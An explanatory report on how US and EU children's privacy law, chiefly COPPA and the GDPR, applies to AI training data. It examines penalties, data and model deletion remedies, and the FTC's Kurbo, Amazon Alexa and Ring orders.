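# Lessons from children's privacy enforcement for regulating AI training data

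## Children's privacy law and the remedies regulators use

Children's privacy law limits what data online services may collect from minors and how they may use it. In the United States, the main statute is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers people of every age and gives children some extra protection. Both laws predate chatbots trained on large parts of the web, and regulators now have to work out what the laws let them require of a company that trained a model on data it had no right to collect from children.

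Broadly, a regulator can make a company pay, erase the data, erase the model, or change its conduct under supervision. How much each remedy achieves depends on what the law forbids and on what happens to a child's data during training.

### COPPA

COPPA defines a child as anyone under 13. Congress left the details of the law to the FTC, whose COPPA Rule took effect in April 2000. A 2013 amendment added photographs, voice recordings and persistent identifiers such as cookies to the definition of personal information (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining COPPA*), and the FTC amended the Rule again in 2025. The current text is in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* (2013) in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations.

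The Rule covers commercial websites, apps and connected devices if they are directed to children, or if the operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child. Whether a service is directed to children is a judgement on the whole picture: the FTC looks at subject matter, cartoon characters, music, advertising and evidence about who really uses the service. An operator cannot escape by banning under-13s in its terms of service, and nobody has to prove that it knew a particular user's age. (A service that attracts children without mainly aiming at them may ask for ages first, in a neutral way, and apply the Rule only to the users it identifies as under 13.)

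COPPA holds general-audience services to a lenient standard, actual knowledge that a user is under 13. FTC staff explain in *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide* that such a service need not ask users' ages. If it asks neutrally, it may rely on the answers, even false ones. Its duties begin when it determines that a particular user is under 13. A company that trains on conversations from a general-audience chatbot can therefore use much of what children typed without breaching COPPA, provided it does not know which messages are theirs.

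COPPA applies to information that an operator collects online *from* children, not to information about children that adults supply. It therefore doesn't cover a photograph of a toddler that a parent posted on a blog, and it seems not to cover a company that later copies the blog to train AI. Most nonprofit organisations are exempt, and teenagers get no protection. A bill called COPPA 2.0 would extend similar protection to everyone under 17, but Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes it as stalled in the House after the Senate passed it unanimously in March 2026.

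Before collecting a child's data, an operator covered by the Rule must post a notice of its practices and send the parent a direct notice listing the data it wants, how it plans to use the data and which third parties will receive it. It must also obtain verifiable parental consent, using a method reasonably calculated to ensure that the person agreeing is the parent. Accepted methods include a signed form, a card payment that triggers a notice to the account holder, a call with trained staff, and a check of the parent's photo ID against a picture of their face. Consent covers the uses in the notice, so the operator must ask again if it makes a material change. Training a model on recordings collected to run a game would very likely be such a change.

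The exceptions that allow collection without consent are narrow. For example, an operator may collect an audio file of a child's voice to answer the child's request, but it must delete the file immediately afterwards and may not use it for anything else, including training a model.

After consenting, parents can still review the information an operator holds about their child, refuse further use of it and direct the operator to delete it, though the operator may then close the child's account. Even if no parent asks for deletion, the operator may keep the information only as long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purpose for which it was collected, and never indefinitely. The Rule defines deletion as removing information so that it is "not maintained in retrievable form" and nobody can retrieve it in the normal course of business. The Rule contains no provision on trained models,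 although the FTC discussed AI training when it made the 2025 amendments.

The FTC can refer a case to the Justice Department, which then sues in federal court on its behalf, as it did against TikTok in 2024. State attorneys general may also sue in federal court under COPPA for their residents. They must normally notify the FTC first, and the FTC may intervene. A state may not open a case against a company while a federal case against that company over the same rule is pending. States can seek an injunction, compliance, damages or restitution, and any other relief the court considers appropriate. A state that wants a model deleted would probably rely on that last category. Parents cannot sue under COPPA. They can complain to the FTC, but it does not resolve individual disputes.

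### How the penalties add up

A breach of the COPPA Rule is treated as a breach of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, so it can lead to civil penalties under the FTC Act. The statutory maximum is $10,000 for each violation (U.S. Code, 2018), which inflation adjustments have raised to $53,088 (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). The maximum did not rise in 2026 because agencies had no cost-of-living adjustment to apply (Federal Maritime Commission, Federal Register, 2026). To collect a penalty, the government must show that the company knew, or that the circumstances fairly imply it knew, that its practice was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. This requirement is separate from whether the company knew a user's age.

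Each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation, so the theoretical maximum penalty rises quickly. If a court treats each child as one violation, a failure affecting 10,000 children could bring a penalty of about $531 million, or nearly $16 billion if it lasted thirty days. Companies do not pay such sums in practice. *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026), a National Law Review note for companies facing the agency, explains that the FTC often opens with a demand close to the maximum and then negotiates. Courts must weigh culpability, past conduct, ability to pay and the effect on the business. FTC staff also consider the number of children, the kind of information and how the company used it, so they could treat using the data for AI training as an aggravating factor.

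### The GDPR

While COPPA prohibits certain collection from certain users, the GDPR makes any use of personal data unlawful unless the organisation responsible (the "controller") has one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. This applies whether the child supplied the data, somebody else supplied it, or the controller scraped it.

Consent is one of the six lawful bases for processing personal data under the GDPR. Where an online service relies on a child's consent, Article 8 sets the age at which the child can give it alone at 16, and member states may lower that to 13. Below that age, a parent must give or authorise the consent. But Article 8 applies only when consent is the basis, and AI developers mostly rely on another one, legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explains how to test that claim in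 *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The developer must name a lawful, clear and real interest, show that no less intrusive method would serve it, and show that the rights of the people in the data do not override it. Article 6 expressly mentions children in that last step, so their data should weigh more heavily against the developer.

To remove doubt about this basis for training, EU governments agreed a negotiating position in October 2026 that would write it into a new article of the GDPR, with no need for consent, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*. The proposal is not law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position around February 2027. The governments would keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so it would remain unclear whether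 a trained model itself contains such data.

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in several cases, including when a controller processed it unlawfully or collected it by offering an online service to a child. Under Article 58, authorities can order erasure without waiting for a request, limit processing temporarily or ban it, and impose fines. Fines run up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A breach of Article 8 alone carries half those maximums. In an opinion on AI models that guides national authorities but does not decide cases, the EDPB says an authority may order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, where that is not possible, the whole dataset, the model, or both. The authority must keep the measure proportionate, and may consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

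### Four kinds of remedy

American and European orders combine the same few ingredients.

| Remedy | What the company must do | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pay a civil penalty or fine, sometimes compensation | Punish |
| Data deletion | Erase the data it unlawfully took or kept | Repair |
| Model deletion, or algorithmic disgorgement | Erase the models and algorithms it built with that data | Remove the benefit |
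| Future conduct with supervision | Obtain consent, limit retention, keep records, report to the regulator | Prevent a repeat |

The purposes overlap in practice. A large enough penalty can also remove the benefit, and the FTC argues that penalties in general can exceed what the wrongdoer earned. But someone has to estimate the benefit's value, and the company keeps the model after paying. Model deletion avoids the valuation because the company loses the model itself, but it is blunt, since a model built on a million lawful records and a thousand unlawful ones is deleted entirely.

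Supervision depends on what happens when a company breaks its promises. Breach of a final FTC order carries a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, with each day counted separately. Most American remedies in this field, including model deletion, come from consent orders, which are binding settlements. In 2022, the FTC obtained model deletion for the first time in a children's case. Companies agreed to those terms, and it is much less clear how far a court would impose model deletion on a company that fought it.

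### What training does to data

A trained model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs examples through the formula, compares each output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large language model has billions of weights or more, and its "right answer" is the next piece of text, but a model with one weight is enough to show the legal problem.

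Suppose a puzzle app predicts how many minutes a child will need by multiplying a weight, which starts at 1, by the puzzle's size in tens of pieces. The first child finishes a 20-piece puzzle in 6 minutes. The app predicted 2, so the error is 4. The training rule adds a tenth of the error times the size to the weight, which becomes 1 + 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 1.8. A second child finishes a 10-piece puzzle in 2 minutes. The app predicted 1.8, so the same rule raises the weight to 1.82.

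Now a regulator finds that the company had no consent for the first child and orders it to erase the record. After the company does so, the weight is still 1.82 and the app still predicts about 5.5 minutes for a 30-piece puzzle, because the formula does not use the records after training. If the company instead retrains from the starting weight of 1 on only the second child's record, the weight becomes 1.1 and the prediction 3.3 minutes. Retraining is the straightforward way to remove the first child's influence, but it is expensive for a very large model, so researchers are looking for cheaper substitutes, known as machine unlearning.

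The weight of 1.82 influences every prediction, but nobody could work out from it how long the first child took. If the company instead trains on the first child alone, over and over, the weight settles at 3, and anyone who knows that the child had a 20-piece puzzle can multiply and get exactly 6 minutes. The model has memorised the record, so a person can still recover it even though it is gone from the database. In large models, memorisation happens most readily with passages that recur many times in the training data, and it can lead a chatbot to complete a child's name with the right phone number. The EDPB accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to produce it, and that outsiders can sometimes extract it. Outsiders may also be able to infer that a particular person's data was in the training set.

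Whether personal data can be extracted from a model matters under both US and European law. Under COPPA's definition of deletion, a parent could argue that a phone number is still in retrievable form if the right prompt makes the model produce it. The same argument would fail for a single model weight, such as 1.82. European law makes a similar distinction. The EDPB considers a model anonymous if the chance of extracting a person's data from it, by any means reasonably likely to be used, is insignificant. The developer must demonstrate this with evidence. If it does, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's later operation, even if the training was unlawful, but the authority can still act on the training itself.

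There are two arguments for deleting a model, and they apply to different models. The first, based on erasure, is that the model still contains children's data. It fails if the developer can show that nothing is recoverable. The second is that the company should not keep what it gained by breaking the law. This argument also applies to the model with the weight of 1.82, because a record the company had no right to use changed the app's predictions.

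## Kurbo, 2022: the first order to delete models built on children's data

The first children's privacy case to end in an order to delete models concerned a diet app. In April 2014, the San Francisco company Kurbo launched a weight-management service for children aged eight and over, teenagers and families. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, bought the company in August 2018 and relaunched the app a year later as Kurbo by WW. Children logged their meals, exercise and weight, and the app sorted foods into red, yellow and green. In Apple's App Store, the companies promoted a review by an 11-year-old girl who had lost "10 pounds in 3 months".

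The main public account of the case is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), which the department filed for the FTC on 16 February 2022. Its claims remain allegations because the companies settled the same day.

### What the companies did

The department counted more than 279,500 users between the launch and February 2020. The age entered for at least 18,600 of them was under 13. The companies could hardly claim not to know those ages, since the app used them to calculate each child's body mass index. The department could therefore argue both that Kurbo was directed to children and that its owners actually knew it had child users, either of which is enough for COPPA to apply.

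Until at least September 2019, the sign-up screen asked users to register either as a parent supporting a child or as someone at least 13, so children could easily tell which answer would let them sign up alone. Hundreds of children claimed to be at least 13, then corrected their birthdates in their profiles, and the app let them keep using it. The companies started closing these accounts only after FTC staff contacted them. The new sign-up screen dropped the words "at least 13", but anyone who entered a younger birthdate got a message saying that children under 13 needed a parent's permission. In the department's view, this still told children what to enter.

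The app gave parents no notice about data collection until November 2019, and then put the notice behind a series of hyperlinks that nobody had to click. Around the end of that year the companies added a box to tick, but until August 2021 they did nothing to check that the person ticking it was a parent. Families who bought the premium service on the website supplied a credit card number, which is an accepted way of showing parental consent. The department argued that this consent was also invalid because the preceding notice was incomplete.

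Until August 2021, the companies also kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked them to delete it, even if the account had been inactive for years. They then set a limit of three years, whether or not the child still used the app.

The department brought a single count based on these allegations, for violating the COPPA Rule. It asked the court for civil penalties, a permanent injunction, its costs and any other relief the court thought proper. It did not allege that either company had trained a model or ask for any model to be deleted.

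### What the order required

The court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022. WW and Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million, or about $81 for each of the 18,600 users they could tell were under 13. The maximum penalty at the time was $43,792 per violation, or about $815 million in total if each child counted as one violation. The department counted each collection, use or disclosure of a child's information as a separate violation, which would have made the maximum higher.

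The other terms appear in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley that quotes the order at length. Within 30 days, the companies had to destroy the personal information from every account whose holder had not by then received direct notice and given verifiable parental consent. In future they could keep a child's data for at most one year after the child last logged food, weight or activity, and they had to publish the retention schedule. Within 90 days, they had to delete or destroy any "Affected Work Product" and confirm this to the FTC in a sworn statement.

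The order defined Affected Work Product as every model or algorithm that the companies had "developed in whole or in part" with children's personal information from the Kurbo service. Suppose WW had trained a model on the logs of all 279,500 users to predict who would give up within a month. Children whose ages the companies knew would account for about one record in fifteen, but the companies would have to delete the whole model. The same would be true if the training data held one child's log and a million adults' logs, because "in part" sets no minimum.

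If WW's engineers had adapted this model for adult Weight Watchers members by adjusting its weights using only adults' data, the new weights would still derive partly from the children's logs. On a natural reading of the order, WW would have had to delete the adult model as well. "Developed" is probably also broader than "trained". If the engineers had built ten versions on adult data and used the children's logs only to pick the best, they would still have used those logs to develop the version they chose. The companies could keep the formula for body mass index, because they only applied it to children and did not develop it from their data.

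The definition also had no exception for consent. If a parent gave permission within the 30 days, the companies could keep the child's log, but the order, read literally, still required them to destroy a model built on it. The FTC's later order in *United States v. Edmodo, LLC*, a case about classroom software, covered only models built on data the company had collected without a parent's consent or a school's authorisation.

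### From Cambridge Analytica to Kurbo

Lawyers trace the clause to two earlier cases about adults' data, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

The earlier of these cases concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that wanted to predict voters' personalities from their Facebook accounts. *Opinion of the Commission*, by Commissioner Noah Phillips, describes how Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University lecturer, had survey firms pay 250,000 to 270,000 people a few dollars each to answer questions and share their Facebook data. Kogan used their answers and the pages they had "liked" to train an algorithm that could estimate personality from likes alone. He then ran it on 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, who had not taken the survey, and matched the American results to voter records. Half the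 participants had at first refused to share their data, so the app assured them that it would not download their names or any other identifiable information, but it still collected their Facebook user IDs.

Deleting only the survey answers would have left Cambridge Analytica with an algorithm that worked without them. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 therefore required the company to delete both the data and everything it had derived from them "in whole or in part", expressly including algorithms and equations.

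The next case was against Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever and developed face recognition technology that it sold under the name Paravision. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it would apply face recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, introduced the term Affected Work Product. A commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) called the settlement the first by the FTC to require the deletion of intellectual property built on unlawfully obtained data, but Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, had accepted similar terms in 2019.

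| | Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Everalbum, 2021 | Kurbo, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company had to delete, besides data | Any information or work product, including algorithms or equations | Models or algorithms | Models or algorithms |
| Required link to the data | "Originated, in whole or in part" from it | "Developed in whole or in part" using it | "Developed in whole or in part" using it |
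| Data in question | Facebook data the app collected | Ever users' biometric information, including photographs of them | Children's personal information from Kurbo |
| Deadline | 10 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Alleged breach | Deception | Deception | COPPA Rule |
| How the order came about | Default | Settlement | Settlement, approved by a court |
| Payment | None | None | $1.5 million |

The wording of deletion orders narrowed after 2019. Cambridge Analytica had to delete any information that came from the Facebook data, which would include a spreadsheet of personality scores. The Everalbum order's definition of what had to be deleted covered only models and algorithms, although a separate clause covered face embeddings, the strings of numbers that describe a face. The Kurbo order reused the Everalbum wording almost unchanged, replacing biometric information with children's personal information.

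Cambridge Analytica existed to exploit its algorithm, and Everalbum's business was face recognition. The larger change in Kurbo was that the government obtained the same clause without a comparable product to point to.

### The FTC's authority to order deletion

No statute that the FTC enforced in these cases mentions models. The Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum orders rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices and allows the FTC to order a company to stop. It does not allow civil penalties for a first offence, as the FTC (2021) explained in a letter to the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group that had criticised the lack of a fine for Everalbum. Deletion was therefore the only immediate loss the company suffered. (Commissioner Rohit Chopra favoured a way round this, according to JD Supra. Another provision allows penalties against a company that knew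 the FTC had already condemned the same conduct in an earlier order.)

A breach of the COPPA Rule gives the government more legal remedies. Besides seeking penalties, the Justice Department invoked two other parts of the FTC Act against Kurbo. Section 13(b) lets a court grant injunctions, and Section 19 lets it grant whatever relief it finds necessary to redress injury to consumers, such as refunds or damages.

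The Supreme Court had narrowed Section 13(b) ten months earlier in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (April 2021), a case about a payday lender. The lower courts had awarded the FTC $1.27 billion for consumers. The justices held unanimously that the section does not authorise such awards, because its language concerns stopping ongoing or imminent conduct, not repaying past gains. The ruling did not affect civil penalties or Section 19.

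AMG was about money, and its effect on model deletion is uncertain. It gave the FTC a reason to ask for deletion more often, because deleting a model is one way to remove a company's gain when the agency cannot take its profits. But a company could also cite AMG to argue that destroying a model it has already built is just as backward-looking as disgorgement, which ordinarily means giving up profits. The FTC could answer that the company benefits from the unlawful data every time it runs the model, so deletion stops an ongoing benefit. COPPA supports that answer a little, because it prohibits using a child's data without consent as well as collecting it. But a trained model runs without the records, as the puzzle app with its weight of 1.82 did, and a judge might not accept that running the model counts as using them.

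Under Section 19, the government would also have to explain how destroying a model redresses an injury to the child, which would be hard if the model has memorised nothing about them.

No American court appears to have ruled on these arguments in an FTC case. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint, so the commissioners, rather than a court, decided the case on undisputed facts. Everalbum waived its right to judicial review. In Kurbo, the two sides filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2022) on the same day as the complaint and told the court they had resolved every issue. A judge who approves an agreed order does not decide whether the court could have imposed each term after a trial.

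Phillips's opinion in Cambridge Analytica comes closest to a reasoned decision. It relies on Supreme Court cases that allow the FTC to frame an order broadly enough to prevent similar violations. It then describes the clause on algorithms in one sentence, without separately justifying it. Nobody had opposed the clause, so Phillips had no objection to answer.

### Whether deletion is proportionate

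Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chairwoman, gave the usual justification for deletion orders in a February 2021 speech. The FTC routinely makes sellers hand over money they earned by deceiving customers, and Slaughter argued that for the same reason it should make companies give up algorithms they built with unlawfully obtained data. Later that year, she wrote in an article with Janice Kopec and Mohamad Batal that such companies should "not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" they developed with it (quoted in an early draft of Hutson and Winters 2022). Commissioner Chopra thought the Everalbum settlement corrected a mistake. In a statement that the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* reproduces, he said commissioners had previously voted to let companies keep algorithms that owed much of their value to ill-gotten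 data.

In *Algorithmic Destruction*, the law professor Tiffany Li starts from the weakness of data deletion that the puzzle app illustrated and presents destroying models as a possible remedy, though one with its own flaws. Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters go further in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, arguing that businesses that cause algorithmic harm should have to delete significant parts of their AI work, including datasets, algorithms and models.

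Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, is the main academic critic of model deletion. In an early version of the argument, *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) holds that the remedy would probably be disproportionate and unlawful in many realistic cases. The paper's example is the copyright suit by *The New York Times* against OpenAI, in which the newspaper has asked for the destruction of models trained on its articles. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) attributes the problem to the "in part" standard, under which a model must be deleted however little the unlawful data contributed to it, even if it contributed nothing.

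Suppose two companies each collect data from 18,600 children without consent. One trains a small model on those records alone, at a cost of $50,000. The other mixes its records with 50 million lawful ones and spends $50 million on training. Both wronged the same number of children in the same way, but deletion costs the second company a thousand times as much. A third company collects ten times as many children's records but never trains a model, so the clause costs it nothing. A civil penalty can at least rise with the number of children and the seriousness of the breach.

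Supporters have reasonable answers to part of this objection. If a company lost only the value that children's data had added, breaking the law would often be profitable, since regulators catch only some offenders. It is also hard to measure how much of a model's performance comes from one record in fifteen. And a company that loses a model can usually build another from its lawful data, so it loses the cost of retraining and the time without a product. That loss might be modest for an app the size of Kurbo. It would be much larger for a general-purpose model that took months and enormous sums to train, and the objection seems to me hard to answer in that case if children's records made up a tiny share of the data.

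Wilf-Townsend would keep the remedy but have courts and agencies weigh it as they weigh other equitable relief, by asking how culpable the company was, how the hardship of deletion compares with the harm, and whether a narrower order would do. European authorities already have to consider proportionality and retraining under the EDPB's opinion. WW and Kurbo would have done badly on culpability, since they knew the children's ages and were handling health data. The other two questions have no public answer, because the settlement contains no such analysis.

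Defence lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* that the government had not accused the companies of training or using an algorithm with the children's data or identified any Affected Work Product. The firm concluded that the FTC might now seek the clause in any data case, whether or not the violation involved a model. The public debate has blurred this point. According to the FTC, Chair Lina Khan announced that the companies would have to "destroy any algorithms derived from" the data, which could easily suggest that some existed. Hutson and Winters refer to an app, apparently Kurbo, that used minors' data to train nutrition models, but the Justice Department never alleged that Kurbo did this.

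There is a fair reason to include the clause even if a company turns out to have no models. Investigators may not know everything it has built, and the sworn statement makes people with access to its systems responsible for finding out. This takes some work, because somebody has to trace where the children's data went before signing under penalty of perjury, and a company with poor records may have to delete models it only suspects were built on that data. But if Kurbo had no models, the case is weak evidence that the FTC can make a company give up a valuable one.

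### What happened to the models

The sworn statement from WW and Kurbo was due by 1 June 2022. Neither the FTC nor the Justice Department appears to have published it, so the public cannot tell how many models, if any, the companies destroyed. The FTC still lists the case as pending.

The public record on Everalbum is better because the World Privacy Forum asked the FTC to publish the company's compliance report and the agency agreed. A year after the order, the company, by then renamed Paravision, reported that it had submitted written statements confirming the required deletions, but it did not name or describe any model it had deleted. It also said that it had closed the Ever app in September 2020, months before the order took effect, and that the technology it was selling had not been trained on Ever users' data. It said its training images came from public datasets, consenting employees,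 and suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area that were contractually required to obtain consent.

Paravision was still in business after the deletion order and described its technology as among the highest ranked in the world. Outsiders can't tell how much the order hurt the company without knowing which models it deleted and when it built their replacements.

The FTC could in principle check such statements. Everalbum's order lets the agency demand records at ten days' notice, interview employees who agree to it, and send investigators posing as customers. The order lasts at least twenty years, but it does not require an independent audit of the deletion. The Cambridge Analytica case is an example of why an audit might matter. After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that Kogan and the consultancy's affiliates delete the data they had taken. Kogan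 and SCL Elections, one of the affiliates, certified that they had done so. When the FTC decided the case four years later, Phillips wrote that other people or organisations still had the data.

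## Amazon Alexa, 2023: children's voices kept to train speech recognition

A year after the Kurbo settlement, the U.S. Department of Justice sued Amazon, partly over the training of algorithms. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, had recorded hundreds of thousands of children. According to the department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed for the FTC on 31 May, Amazon stored the recordings indefinitely, partly to improve Alexa, and kept transcripts for the same purpose after parents had asked it to delete them. Amazon settled at once without admitting or denying the allegations.

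### What Amazon recorded and kept

Amazon's Echo speakers listen for a wake word, usually "Alexa", and save what follows as an audio file and a written transcript. In May 2018, Amazon launched a children's version, the Echo Dot Kids Edition, with parental controls, audiobooks and voice games. A parent created a profile containing the child's name, birth date and gender, and Amazon used persistent identifiers to link each recording and transcript to that profile. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own profiles.

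The department objected to what Amazon did with these children's recordings after making them, and did not allege that Amazon had recorded the children without their parents' consent. By default, Amazon stored recordings forever, even if the child had stopped using Alexa years before. In September 2019, two months after the FTC first formally demanded information, Amazon let users choose automatic deletion after three or eighteen months, but indefinite storage remained the default.

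Until mid-2019, when parents pressed "delete recording", the play button and the written text disappeared from the screen, but Amazon erased only the audio. It kept the transcript in another data store, where staff could still use it to improve products. Amazon also had trouble deleting location data from the Alexa app. It discovered the fault in February 2018, marked it as corrected that October, learned in April 2019 that it had not been fixed, and was still finding deletion errors in early 2022.

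The department alleged that Amazon broke the COPPA Rule by keeping children's recordings too long, not telling parents the truth about deletion, and not deleting transcripts on request. Three further counts, under the FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, covered users of all ages.

### Why children's speech was valuable

The complaint called the children's recordings "a valuable data bank for training the Alexa algorithm", because children speak differently from adults. *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026) explains that young children swap or skip sounds, leave sentences unfinished, and vary more in their speech than adults do. The word error rate of speech recognition systems, the proportion of words they get wrong, remains higher for children even after developers train the systems further on children's speech, according to *Causal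 Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025). *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) tested OpenAI's Whisper model on conversations between children and adults. It found much higher error rates for the children, and attributed this partly to Whisper's training data, which probably came mostly from adults.

More recordings of children would help, but they are scarce. According to the Italian study, this is because researchers need parental consent and ethical safeguards, and young children can't sit through hours of recording. Amazon already had the parents' consent and a microphone in the home, so it collected such recordings as a by-product of answering children's questions. The complaint did not quantify how much the recordings had improved Alexa.

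### Does improving a model justify keeping the data?

Under the COPPA Rule, how long a company may keep children's data depends on why it collected the data. Amazon gave three purposes for keeping recordings: responding to children's commands, letting parents review them, and improving speech recognition. The department replied that responding takes a few seconds and that the other two purposes do not require keeping recordings forever.

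It gave no further reasoning about improvement, which is the difficult purpose for AI developers because a speech model can always be improved. Engineers may want old recordings to train a new model from scratch or to compare two versions on the same test set. But those uses would justify keeping only a sample for a fixed period, and Amazon could replace old recordings with new ones from its current users.

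*Amazon's Ring and Alexa privacy charges include lessons* (Meyer, 2023) quotes a statement by Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, which Chair Lina Khan and Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter joined: "Machine learning is no excuse to break the law." The commissioners added that wanting to improve its algorithms does not exempt a company from a legal ban on indefinite retention, and that it must collect and keep its training data lawfully. In the FTC's announcement, Samuel Levine, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, told companies that COPPA does not let them keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms".

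These statements do not bind a court, and no judge ruled on the point. They also concern indefinite retention, so a company that tells parents it will train on recordings for six months and then erases them could comply with everything the commissioners wrote. The FTC's 2025 amendments added the ban on indefinite retention to the text of the COPPA Rule.

Amazon denied breaking the law. It said in its public response that it had discussed its approach with the FTC before launching the children's service, required verifiable parental consent, and kept recordings until parents deleted them, both to let parents review them and to "provide and improve our services". It described parents' current controls over recordings and transcripts, but did not specifically address the transcripts it had allegedly kept until 2019. A spokesperson told Fortune that the settlement required only "a small modification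 to our already strong practices", which was nearly accurate for Alexa.

### The order, clause by clause

Judge Tana Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington signed the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) on 19 July. It required Amazon to pay a $25 million civil penalty within seven days. That is at most $31 for each child with a profile, compared with about $81 in the Kurbo case. Amazon's annual revenue exceeded $380 billion, so the penalty equaled about 35 minutes of revenue.

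Next, Amazon had six months to set up a process for finding child profiles that nobody had used for 18 months. It must delete the child's personal information within 90 days of identifying such a profile, unless the parent asks to keep it or the child returns. This reverses the old default for abandoned accounts, since Amazon now deletes the data if the parent does nothing. The requirement does little for children who keep using Alexa. One request a year keeps a profile active, and only the COPPA Rule, not the order, limits how long Amazon may store the child's earlier recordings.

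Amazon must also honour deletion requests, publish its retention purposes and deletion methods, and stop misrepresenting them. It may not use deleted data to create or improve any "Data Product". The term covers any model, derived data or other tool that Amazon developed using children's personal information or any user's voice or app location data. It expressly includes predictions, and services that such data "improved or enhanced".

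Although that definition looks broad, Amazon did not have to delete any trained model. Under the next sentence of the order, the ban "does not limit Defendant's use of any Data Product created prior to" the deletion. The timing of each deletion therefore matters. If a child last spoke to an Echo on 1 January 2024, the profile became inactive in July 2025, and Amazon had another 90 days after identifying it to delete the recordings. The order did not stop Amazon from training on them during those 21 months or so, and Amazon can keep using any model it trained in that time.

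The ban also contains an apparent drafting error. It applies to deletions under Section I, which covers inactive profiles, and Sections IV(A) and IV(B), which cover public notices. It omits Section III(B), which covers parents' deletion requests. A court would probably read the ban as the parties evidently intended, since the FTC described it as applying to data that customers had asked Amazon to delete.

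### Ring

On the day the department sued Amazon, the FTC sued Ring, a maker of home security cameras that Amazon had bought in February 2018. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleged that Ring had given its employees and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine access to customers' videos, including footage from children's bedrooms, and that some of these workers had labelled people and objects in the videos to train algorithms. Until December 2017, Ring disclosed that it might use customers' recordings for "product improvement and development" only in a passage deep in its terms of service. The FTC brought this case under the FTC Act alone, not COPPA.

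The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) required Ring to delete videos collected before March 2018 that its staff had reviewed and annotated for research and development. Ring also had to delete models and algorithms "developed in whole or in part" from that work. This is the Kurbo clause with two limits added. Ring had to delete only models that it had identified or could reasonably identify as coming from those videos, and it could keep a model if deletion was "technically infeasible", provided its chief executive named the model and explained the problem in a sworn statement. The order does not define infeasibility. Because deleting a file is easy, the exception presumably concerns models that other systems depend on, but a company could say that of almost any model it still uses.

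| | Alexa order | Ring order |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Children's personal information, plus voice and app location data from users of any age, after deletion | Annotated home videos from before March 2018 |
| Existing models | Amazon may keep using them | Ring must delete them within 90 days, unless infeasible |
| Future training | Amazon may not use the deleted data | Ring must erase the old videos and generally needs express consent for staff to review new ones |
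| Outside assessor | None | An initial assessment, then one every two years for 20 years |
| Payment | $25 million civil penalty | $5.8 million for customer refunds |

Public discussion often failed to distinguish the two orders. FTC staff grouped both with Kurbo as cases in which companies had to "delete or refrain from generating data products", without specifying which requirement applied to which company. Meyer called Amazon the highest-profile target of an order to destroy algorithms, but only its subsidiary Ring was under such an order. In its public response, Ring (2023) denied breaking the law and said it had fixed the problems before the FTC began its inquiry, but did not mention deleting models.

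### What the wording means for a speech model in use

Suppose Amazon trained a speech model in 2019 on ten million transcribed utterances, including 10,000 from transcripts it had kept after parents asked for their deletion. Under the Alexa order, Amazon could keep running that model. It could also train the model further on new recordings, because the model is a Data Product that existed before the deletion. The improved version would start from the old weights, so any effect of the children's data on them would carry over. Amazon could even use the old model to transcribe new recordings, then train a successor on the results. Under the Ring order's wording, Amazon would have to delete the 2019 model unless that was infeasible, and the words "in part" would probably cover the improved version too.

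A ban on future use has more effect when a company trains a new model from random weights. Amazon would have to train such a model without the deleted recordings, although new ones could make up for some of the loss.

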